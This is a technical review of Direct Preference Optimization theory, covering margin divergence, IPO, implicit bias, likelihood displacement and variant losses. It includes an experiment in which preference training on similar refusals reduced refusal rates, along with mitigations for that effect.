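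These results support the distinction between unbounded and bounded margins, but they do not confirm logarithmic growth. If h = 1,540 and β = 0.1, then m = 154 and the sigmoid weight is about 10⁻⁶⁷. A single pair under gradient flow would need β²t ≈ e^154 to reach this margin. Larger gradients in a real network speed up the flow, but a billionfold speed-up adds only about 21 to m.

One likely reason for the discrepancy is Adam, the optimiser used in the experiments. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which can cancel much of the decline in the weight. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Adam changes how fast the margins grow per training step and preserves only whether they are bounded. Their logarithmic curve explained 85% of the variance in DPO's measured margins.

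### When labellers disagree

So far the pair has had the same label every time. If labellers instead prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, the expected loss has the derivative σ(m) − p with respect to the margin m for y₁ over y₂, as in the argument for equivalence with RLHF. Multiplying this by ∇m = βD, where D is ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x), gives the expected gradient

−β(p − σ(m)) D

The weight is now the true preference probability minus the predicted one. When it is negative, training narrows the margin. When p = 1, it equals the sigmoid weight.

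The same holds for a response that appears in many pairs. The total coefficient on ∇log π(y|x) is proportional to how often y appears times the gap between y's true average win rate and the average win rate the policy predicts for it. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 0 and −1 and equally common pairs, A wins 81% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 19%. The reference policy predicts 50% for each, so the first step pushes A up and C down equally hard, with no net push on B.

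*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that one gradient step makes a response more probable if its true win rate exceeds the predicted one, and less probable if it is lower. The paper's formula for the change contains only the response's own gradient, so it omits the effects of other responses on shared parameters.

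The gap can also be split into (p − ½) − (σ(m) − ½). *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) proves a version of this decomposition for the whole population loss. The first part is a constant push from the labels. The second starts at zero and pulls every predicted probability back towards one half, and hence every margin towards its value under the reference policy. The two parts can balance when p is below 1, but when p = 1 the push is ½ and the pull only approaches ½, so the margin keeps growing.

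An isolated pair settles where σ(m) = p, which means

m = log(p/(1 − p))

Near this point the remaining error in m shrinks exponentially, at a rate of β²p(1 − p) in the time units used above. If 80% of labellers prefer y₁, the margin settles at log 4 ≈ 1.39. The effect of this modest margin on the policy depends on β. With β = 0.1, h is 13.9, and the odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the reference policy produced the two responses equally often, the trained policy almost never produces y₂, even though a fifth of labellers prefer it. With β = 0.5 the factor is 16, and with β = 1 it is 4. The exact RLHF optimum has the same factors, so they result from the objective and are not an error introduced by DPO.

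Xu and colleagues tested this prediction by reversing a share of the labels. With no reversals, DPO's final margin was 1,041. Reversing 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels reduced it to 114, 97 and 64. The isolated-pair formula with β = 0.1 predicts 29, 22 and 14. The measured margins are 3.9 to 4.6 times the predicted ones, but they fall roughly as predicted as the share of reversed labels rises. Xu and colleagues remove most of the difference by fitting a smaller β.

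The formula also assumes that each pair is labeled both ways in the right proportions. In a typical dataset each pair has only one label, correct or reversed, so conflicting labels can limit a pair's margin only if training on one pair affects another.

The whole gradient is zero only when the gaps, each multiplied by its own direction D, sum to zero. A policy that predicts every preference probability correctly, and so minimises the population loss, satisfies this condition. When pairs share parameters, terms with nonzero gaps can also cancel. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives the condition that the gap averages to zero when both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is too weak, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap, so the average is zero for every policy.

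### Pairs that share parameters

For N pairs and any differentiable policy, gradient flow on the empirical loss changes the margin of pair j at the rate

dm_j/dt = (1/N) Σ_i σ(−m_i) ∇m_i·∇m_j

To first order, a gradient step on pair i changes pair j's margin in proportion to i's weight and the inner product of the two margin gradients. The step raises j's margin when the inner product is positive and lowers it when the inner product is negative. The term with i = j is never negative, so only other pairs can lower a pair's margin.

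Im and Li calculate the alignment for a simplified language model that trains only its last layer and answers with one token. The product ∇m_i·∇m_j is then β² times two factors that stay constant during training:

- *Preference sharing* compares the responses. It is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token and reject the same token, 0 if they have no tokens in common, and −2 if one pair reverses the other's preference.
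- *Embedding correlation* is the dot product of the vectors with which the model represents the two prompts.

Each prompt in their main dataset is a question about whether the model would say a given statement. For teaching risk aversion, the preferred answer is "Yes" to a statement about playing safe and "No" to one about enjoying large risks. The two prompts share most of their words but have opposite preferred answers. Suppose their embeddings have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. At the start, both pairs have a weight of 0.5. Apart from the common factor β²/N, each margin then grows at a rate of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, half the rate without the other pair. If the dot product were 0.9, each margin would grow at a tenth of the rate without the other pair.

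Interference can also undo earlier learning. Suppose the first pair has reached m = 2, where its weight is 0.119, while the second is still at 0. With a dot product of 0.5, the first margin changes at a rate of 0.119 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ −0.26, so it falls. A pair that the policy has learned well contributes little to the gradient, so changes in its margin depend largely on pairs that the policy has not yet learned.

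Xu and colleagues call this gradient concentration and predict that a stronger penalty on rejected responses makes it worse. In their test on 50 hard examples, accuracy was 91% at a quarter of DPO's penalty, 97% at half and 87% at three quarters. Standard DPO's accuracy ranged from 82% to 98% across three random seeds, which is too much variation for these results to establish the mechanism.

Some coupling is useful because it lets preference training generalise to pairs outside the dataset. The equation for dm_j/dt also describes these pairs, provided that the sum runs only over training pairs. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more probable.

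Im and Li use this fact to prove a guarantee for data with K concepts, such as personality traits. Each concept has two clusters of prompts, one for statements that match it and one for statements that oppose it, with Q training examples per cluster. With high probability, every training margin is positive after a time proportional to K/β², provided that the clusters are tight enough, different concepts overlap little, and Q is large. The guarantee covers an early phase of training, when all margins are below log 3 ≈ 1.1 and every weight is still between 0.25 and 0.5.

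A second theorem bounds the share of new pairs that the policy orders wrongly. The simplified bound is 2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4)/6), which drops below 1 only when each cluster has more than five billion examples.

In more informative experiments at realistic sizes, Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 2 on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 behaviours at once. Margins grew more slowly with more behaviours, on both training and test statements, as the factor of K predicts. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the embeddings of different behaviours shared a large component and were nearly orthogonal without it, which also matches the theory's assumptions.

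Im and Li's equations for responses of several tokens contain extra terms that depend on the model's current output probabilities, so the coupling between pairs changes during training even when the embeddings stay fixed.

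## Late 2023: one-sided preferences leave the loss without a minimum

When a pair always has the same label, its margin grows without limit, though more and more slowly. In October 2023, Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this is a defect of the objective, because the KL penalty then no longer restrains the policy.

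### Why the KL penalty loses its force

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first is preferred. One extra unit of reward can raise a win rate from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%, and the RLHF objective rewards both equally. If labellers always prefer y₁ to y₂, then p = 1, which no finite difference in reward can produce. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of y₁ over y₂ by exp(difference/β), so as the difference goes to infinity, the probability of y₂ goes to zero for every β.

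The labels in a dataset can be unanimous even when people disagree. Azar and colleagues consider a pair on which 80% of people prefer y₁. Three independent labels will all favour y₁ about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect practical datasets to have one label per pair, or a few at most.

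Two-stage RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models underfit, partly because developers regularise them, so their rewards stay finite. Suppose the fitted reward difference is 5 in favour of y₁ and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. RLHF's optimal policy then produces y₁ 99.3% of the time at β = 1 but only 62% at β = 10, whereas the DPO optimum produces it 100% of the time at both. This doesn't contradict the equivalence of the two methods, which assumes that the reward-fitting loss has a minimiser.

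Azar and colleagues also trained a tabular policy on three responses, with one comparison per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always answered A.

### IPO and what it gives up

Their remedy, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself. The policy maximises its chance of beating a response drawn from μ, the distribution that produced the compared responses, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. The solution has the same form as in RLHF, with a response's average win rate against μ as its reward:

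π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(win rate of y / τ)

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most 1/τ. If there are only two responses, π_ref and μ are both uniform, and y₁ always beats y₂, then their win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, counting a response as winning half the time against itself. The best policy then gives y₁ a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10.

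IPO can reach this solution from pairs alone by minimising the squared error (h − 1/(2τ))². Every pair has the same target, but a response that wins often is pushed up in most of its pairs, so the least-squares fit reproduces the win rates. In the example with A, B and C, a uniform reference and τ = 1 give probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

The bounded reward can obscure large differences in the Bradley–Terry reward. A response that beats a given rival 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.99% of the time have nearly the same win rate, although their Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 4.6. So even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, IPO does not generally find the policy that is best for the true reward.

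IPO can also weaken a preference when given more evidence for it. If the data contain only A over B and B over C, IPO separates the log-ratios of A and C by 1/τ. Adding A over C shrinks this gap to 2/(3τ), because the three gaps cannot all equal IPO's target of 1/(2τ). Fisch and colleagues prove that the gap also shrinks for longer chains.

A third drawback is that zero IPO loss can leave a pair in the wrong order, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. At τ = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e⁵ ≈ 148. If the rejected response was 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference, it is still almost 7 times as likely under the trained policy. But any penalty that actually keeps a policy near its reference will sometimes do this, and the RLHF optimum does it too.

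### Minimisers that abandon the preferred response

Fisch and colleagues asked which policies minimise the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. Each margin can then grow independently. They prove that at every global minimiser the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) is infinite for every pair, for any β. "Minimiser" includes limits here, because no policy with finite logits has a loss of zero. The preferred responses need only have positive probability, so a minimiser can put nearly all of its probability on responses absent from the data.

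For example, let β = 0.1 and suppose the data contain one pair. A third response, which no labeller ever saw, is gibberish.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Gibberish | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| Useful | almost 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | almost 0 | 0.00004 |
| Degenerate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | almost 1 | 0.00004 |

The last two policies have the same loss because they have the same ratio of preferred to rejected probability, even though one nearly always gives the preferred response and the other gives it one time in a million.

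This theorem describes the set of minimisers but does not identify which one training finds. In the theorem's setting, gradient descent from the reference policy avoids the degenerate minimisers, because each step raises the logits of preferred responses, lowers those of rejected responses and leaves the rest unchanged, so probability moves to the preferred responses. This argument does not apply to a language model, because its responses share parameters and an update also changes the scores of responses outside the data.

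### A vanishing gradient with no stationary point

For tabular and log-linear policies, margins are linear in the parameters. If some direction u in parameter space raises every margin in the dataset, then a small move along u from any point lowers every pair's loss, so the gradient is never zero. The loss is also smooth and bounded below, so gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the gradient norm towards zero. Since no finite point has zero gradient, this can happen only if the parameters grow without bound.

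At an ε-stationary point, the small gradient by itself therefore shows only that gradient descent is moving slowly. With a tabular policy and one pair, the gradient norm is √2·βσ(−m). At β = 0.1, it falls below 0.001 once m exceeds 4.9, by which time the odds of the preferred response have grown by a factor of more than 10²¹. At β = 0.001, the norm is about 0.0007 before training starts, so the reference policy is already 0.001-stationary.

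The conclusion is stronger if the data are such that moving one unit along u raises every margin by at least γ. A gradient norm of ε then implies that the average sigmoid weight is at most ε/γ. When ε/γ is small enough, the loss must be close to zero, but the degenerate policy in the table also has a loss close to zero.

### Which way the parameters diverge

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) had already solved the corresponding problem for logistic regression in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Each example is a vector xₙ, with its sign flipped if its label is negative, and the loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(−w·xₙ)). The data are separable if some w makes every score w·xₙ positive. For such data, they prove that gradient descent with a small enough constant step follows

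w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. The norm therefore diverges while the direction w/‖w‖ converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction: among all vectors of length 1, it has the largest minimum score. (For DPO, that means the largest guaranteed rise in m per unit of movement.)

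Once an example's score is large, its weight in the gradient is roughly exp(−score), so the examples with the lowest scores come to dominate the gradient as w grows. The examples that determine the final direction are called support vectors.

Suppose a log-linear policy has two features, β = 1, and the data contain two pairs. In the first pair, the preferred response is 1 higher on the first feature. In the second, it is 3 higher on the second feature. The first gradient step favours the second feature by 3 to 1, because the second pair is easier to separate. But ŵ = (1, 1/3), so the limiting direction favours the first feature by 3 to 1. Under gradient flow on the summed loss, the ratio of the first weight to the second is 2.27 at t = 1,000 and 2.59 at t = 1,000,000.

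Such slow convergence is typical. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as 1/t, while the error in direction generally falls only as 1/log t, so halving that error requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

For a log-linear policy, the theorem implies that all probability eventually goes to whichever response has the highest value of ŵ·ψ(x, y). Neither β nor the reference policy affects which response that is, provided the reference belongs to the same class. It may be one that no labeller saw, such as a response that exaggerates the features labellers preferred.

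### DPO linearised around its starting point

Sasaki and Sato (2026) applied this theorem to language models in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. They replace each margin with its first-order approximation at the starting parameters:

m_i ≈ Φ_i·(θ − θ₀), where Φ_i is the gradient of pair i's margin at θ₀

DPO then becomes logistic regression with the vectors Φ_i as examples. If a single change of parameters raises every margin, the direction of the update converges to the maximum-margin direction, and only the support pairs contribute to this limit.

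The separability assumption is plausible because a large model has far more parameters than there are pairs, so the vectors Φ_i can be linearly independent. If they are, some change of parameters gives the pairs any chosen margins. Independence fails if the same pair appears with both labels, because one vector is then the negative of the other.

Sasaki and Sato also prove that the number of support pairs is at most λ/γ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products Φ_i·Φ_j and γ is the maximum margin. For 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, they report a bound of 14 for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

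The experiments sum each pair's sigmoid weight over training. With 1,000 pairs, the top tenth accounted for about 11% of the total after one epoch. After 1,000 epochs, the top tenth's share was 40% in GPT-2 Small and 44% in GPT-2 Medium. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on a different dataset, it reached 52% and 44% within three epochs. In a run on 100 pairs with GPT-2 Medium, the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses widened from 11.7 after the first epoch to 128.6 after 1,000.

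Sasaki and Sato also claim that DPO updates are sparse. In all five models tested, more than 90% of the entries in a representative Φ_i were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for the gradient used in ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. They attribute this to the gradients of tokens shared by both responses, which cancel. Their theorem assumes that Φ_i is sparse and does not prove it.

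These results fit the maximum-margin account but do not establish it. Any loss whose weight fades as a pair is learned will concentrate its accumulated weight on hard pairs, and the experiments do not compare the direction of the update with the maximum-margin direction. The optimiser also matters, since Soudry and colleagues found that Adam and gradient descent converged to different directions on a simple dataset. The linear approximation is reliable near the starting parameters, but the theorem describes the limit as the parameters move infinitely far away. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout the training of large models.

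### Ways to keep the margins finite

Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one safeguard. It keeps every margin finite, but the resulting policy depends on the stopping time and learning rate as well as on β. Stopping training on an isolated pair at m = 2 gives the policy that would be optimal if 88% of labellers preferred the chosen response, regardless of the actual percentage.

It is also unclear when to stop training. Soudry and colleagues prove that validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t if the maximum-margin direction gets even one validation example wrong. In an image classifier they trained, validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They therefore recommend monitoring the error rate. This suits a classifier, which uses only the sign of the score, but in DPO the probabilities also depend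 on the size of the parameters. A policy can therefore order more held-out pairs correctly while moving ever further from the reference.

Another option is to restrict the parameters to a closed and bounded set, for example by projecting them onto a ball after each step. A continuous loss has a minimum on such a set. With separable data, the minimum lies on the boundary, where the gradient is not zero. For convex problems, *Finding a Stationary Point of a Stochastic Convex Problem* (Areces, Duchi and Sommers, 2026) gives the appropriate test, which is whether some vector pointing out of the set, at right angles to the boundary where it is smooth, cancels the gradient. With β = 0.1 and a limit of h ≤ 20, an isolated pair ends at h = 20, where the loss still has a slope of −0.012. The limit on h determines the policy, and β only affects how quickly training reaches it.

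Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability s. A pair's loss is then the same as if a share s of labellers disagreed with the label, so it is lowest at m = log((1 − s)/s). With s = 0.1 this is 2.2, and the change in the odds of the preferred response again depends on β. The odds rise by a factor of 9 at β = 1 and by about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. Like IPO, smoothing gives every pair the same target, however strong the preference. It also fixes only the ratio between the two responses, so a policy that produces gibberish almost all the time can still minimise the loss.

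Fisch and colleagues instead fit a separate reward model to the data, then train the policy so that its margins match the differences in reward, which are finite and vary from pair to pair. They tested this on summarisation data, controlling how often the longer summary won. Policies trained this way beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time. On ordinary helpfulness data, their best version beat DPO by only 49.7% to 46.9%, with the rest ties. The larger gains came from data with a deliberate length bias, so they are only indirect evidence that unbounded margins worsened DPO's results.

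The loss has a minimum if enough labels disagree, because a pair labeled both ways has a finite best margin. Labels can also disagree across several pairs. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each, the three margins of a tabular policy always sum to zero, and the loss is lowest when all three are zero, as they are at the reference policy. In general, the loss of a tabular policy has a minimum if, whenever one response beat another, some chain of wins leads back from the loser to the winner. Disagreement on one pair does not stop the margin of a separate, unanimously labeled pair from diverging. In a dataset of disjoint pairs with one label each, every margin diverges.

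## 2024: why the preferred response can lose probability

DPO training often makes preferred responses less probable, as several groups reported in 2024. The loss depends on the log-probabilities of the two responses only through their difference, so it can decrease while both fall, as long as the rejected one falls further. Each pair's gradient contains a term that raises the preferred response's probability, but whether gradient descent lowers that probability overall depends on how the two responses share parameters.

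### One step on one pair

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). A gradient step on one pair moves the parameters by c(g_w − g_l), where c is the step size times β times the sigmoid weight. To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this move:

change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ c(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ c(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

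The first change minus the second is c‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin does not shrink. But the first change can have either sign. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), then ‖g_w‖² = 1, g_w·g_l = 2 and ‖g_l‖² = 5. In units of c, the preferred log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3, so the difference between them rises by 2.

The preferred response loses probability when g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so this requires the rejected response's gradient to be longer than the preferred response's and to point in a similar direction. Because c is positive, neither β nor the sigmoid weight affects whether the preferred response gains or loses probability.

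A tabular softmax policy cannot behave this way on a single pair. The vector g_w − g_l has only two nonzero entries there, +1 for the preferred response's logit and −1 for the rejected one's, and the formula gives

change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ c(1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x))

This is positive unless the preferred response already has probability 1. The preferred response's probability also rises for larger steps, because no other logit changes.

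Even in a tabular policy, several pairs can interact so that a preferred response loses probability. Let responses A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and suppose that A beat B, C beat B and C beat D. At the reference policy all three pairs have equal weight, so one step changes the four logits by +1, −2, +2 and −1 units. Each log-probability changes by the change in its logit minus the average change under the policy, which is 1.1 here. A's log-probability therefore falls by 0.1 units, although A won its only comparison, because C's logit rose more.

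Both causes can operate in language models. In Kim and colleagues' one-pair experiment, the preferred response became more probable, but when they took one gradient step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less probable. Their theorem, which omits the effects of shared parameters, predicts a rise in probability for any response that won all its comparisons. They attribute the discrepancy to similarities in meaning between responses.

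### Displacement on a single prompt

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term *likelihood displacement* for when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse.

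Earlier work had attributed the drop to limited model capacity, interactions among many examples or tokens, and the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, repeating this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the preferred token's average starting probability and the average of its lowest probabilities during training.

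| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
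| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as "Yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, it often went to the opposite answer. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

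### Predicting which pairs cause it

The last layer of a language model explains how this can happen. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has an unembedding vector W_z, and its logit is W_z·h. Razin and colleagues simplify the problem by treating h as a parameter that training can change freely.

One step on a pair of single tokens then has two effects. It adds a multiple of h to the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's, which changes the logits as in a tabular policy and raises the preferred token's probability. It also moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes each token z's logit in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l). Only this second effect can lower the preferred token's probability.

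In a made-up example, "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one, yet training can raise the probability of "Yes". Let the unembeddings be (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", so that the first coordinate measures agreement. The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (1, 0), which points towards agreement. Moving h in this direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. If their starting probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their log-probabilities change by −0.1, −1.1 and +1.9, before counting the first effect.

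For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score is the one-step formula for the preferred response with the sign reversed and summed embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in that response's probability. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. The score sets every coefficient to 1, which the researchers justify by their finding that most are positive in practice.

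To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons, and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, training on groups with higher scores lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses more, and training on the groups with the lowest scores raised it. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of the final embeddings, did not predict the changes.

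In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on this dataset, so extra tokens in the rejected response usually increase H_w·H_l. The score therefore partly measures length, which is consistent with the requirement that the rejected response have the larger gradient norm.

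### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The same researchers then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a general reward model to choose when both responses refused or neither did. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The refusal rate on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

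The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. When training pushed two similar refusals apart, both lost probability, and some of it went to answers that complied with the request. Because most labels did not indicate whether to refuse, the result is less of a reversal than it first appears. But no label favoured compliance over refusal, so the labels alone cannot explain the fall in refusals.

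Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss −log π(y_w|x) also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less. The filter mostly selects pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so it both improves the labels and reduces similarity, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

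### The asymmetry between preferred and rejected responses

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) located the problem in the loss itself. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, they differentiated the loss with respect to x₁ = π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) and x₂ = π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x). In magnitude, the derivative for the preferred response is x₂/x₁ times the derivative for the rejected one. Once x₁ exceeds x₂, the rejected response has the larger derivative, and they conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

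Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, made the corresponding calculation for the probabilities themselves:

|∂L/∂π(y_l|x)| / |∂L/∂π(y_w|x)| = π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)

When β < 1 and the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability goes to infinity, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability goes to zero. Yan and colleagues infer that DPO degrades into suppressing rejected responses, and that probability spreads to responses outside the data.

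These derivatives are correct, but gradient descent adjusts θ rather than the probabilities themselves, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by ∇π = π∇log π. The factor of π cancels the imbalance and leaves coefficients of equal size, −βσ(−m) on ∇log π(y_w|x) and +βσ(−m) on ∇log π(y_l|x).

Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is 500 times as large as that for the preferred one. Yet a small step on a tabular policy raises the preferred probability by 0.25 per unit of step size and lowers the rejected one by only 0.0015. The log probability of the preferred response rises by 0.50 per unit, while that of the rejected one falls by 1.50, a ratio of 3 rather than 500. This remaining asymmetry arises because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

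Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem, because the derivatives of the reward-model loss with respect to the two rewards are equal and opposite. The DPO loss has the same property with respect to its implicit rewards. The contrast arises because they differentiate the two losses with respect to different variables.

Their explanation of why preferred responses lose probability relies on another claim, that the two responses share tokens and patterns. This is the mechanism in the one-step formula, and their toy experiment supports it. They trained a small neural network on four prompts and ten responses, with one correct response per prompt that was preferred in every comparison. The correct responses first gained probability, then lost some of it to responses outside the data. A tabular policy trained on the same comparisons would keep raising the probability of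 the correct response, so the later fall must come from shared network weights.

### Changing how strongly the loss pushes each response

Several modifications reduce how strongly training lowers the rejected response's probability. Yan and colleagues used separate values of β for the preferred and rejected responses. With the preferred response's β fixed at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's β improved poem generation at first, but the gains became inconsistent below about 0.08.

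The simplest version is DPO-Shift (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − f g_w·g_l. With the earlier gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), f = 0.5 stops it from falling, but the margin between the two log-probabilities grows by 0.5 units instead of 2. A theorem in the paper compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. To first order, DPO-Shift gives the preferred response a higher log-probability if g_w·g_l is positive on a weighted average over pairs, and a smaller margin if g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² is negative on average. The theorem does not guarantee either condition, so the researchers checked both on UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. Both averages had the expected sign. The first quantity was positive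 for 71% of pairs, and the second was negative for 82%.

In experiments, setting f = 0.95 made preferred responses much more probable than DPO did. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 4.5 on held-out preferred responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. The answers were not reliably better. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model scores from 1 to 10, the same setting scored 6.44 and DPO scored 6.51. The best Llama setting scored 6.74, but only 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO. For Qwen 2-7B, only 3 did.

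Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same probability derivatives as Yan and colleagues and call their imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. Their own first theorem gives DPO equal and opposite updates to the two logits, under the assumption that different logits have nearly orthogonal gradients. Their remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the preferred log-ratio by λ and the rejected one by 1 − λ, where

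λ = log π(y_l|x) / (log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x))

so λ exceeds ½ when the preferred response is the more probable one.

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, Balanced-DPO produced safe responses 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for DPO, and also scored higher on helpfulness. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the safe share rose from 78.3% to 81.9%. These gains do not establish the proposed cause, because when the two responses are about equally probable, λ is close to ½, which has nearly the same effect as halving β. A simpler variant that only strengthened the preferred response's gradient reached 77.7% on SafeRLHF, so reweighting probably accounts for part of the improvement.

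### Changing the penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, looked for the cause in the KL penalty. An f-divergence replaces it with

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives back the KL divergence. For other choices, the derivation of DPO still works and yields a margin of β times the difference between the two values of f′(π/π_ref). Earlier work required f to be convex. Pipano and colleagues prove that, for continuously differentiable f with a limiting slope at zero, the derivation works exactly when this slope is −∞.

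They also prove that the same loss follows from a weaker penalty, which sums only over the responses in the dataset and so doesn't restrain the others. If f has its unique minimum at some c ≤ 1, and for each compared response there is one outside the data with at least as high a reward, then every optimum of the weakly penalised problem gives each compared response at most c times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, c = 1/e, so even preferred responses keep at most 37% of their reference probability.

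A function whose minimum is at 1 or above avoids this conclusion. The paper proves that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement in that problem, but does not show that it is sufficient. The theorem also describes only optima, so it does not predict what gradient descent will do from the reference policy. For instance, in a tabular policy with one pair, DPO has c = 1/e and still raises the preferred response's probability at every step.

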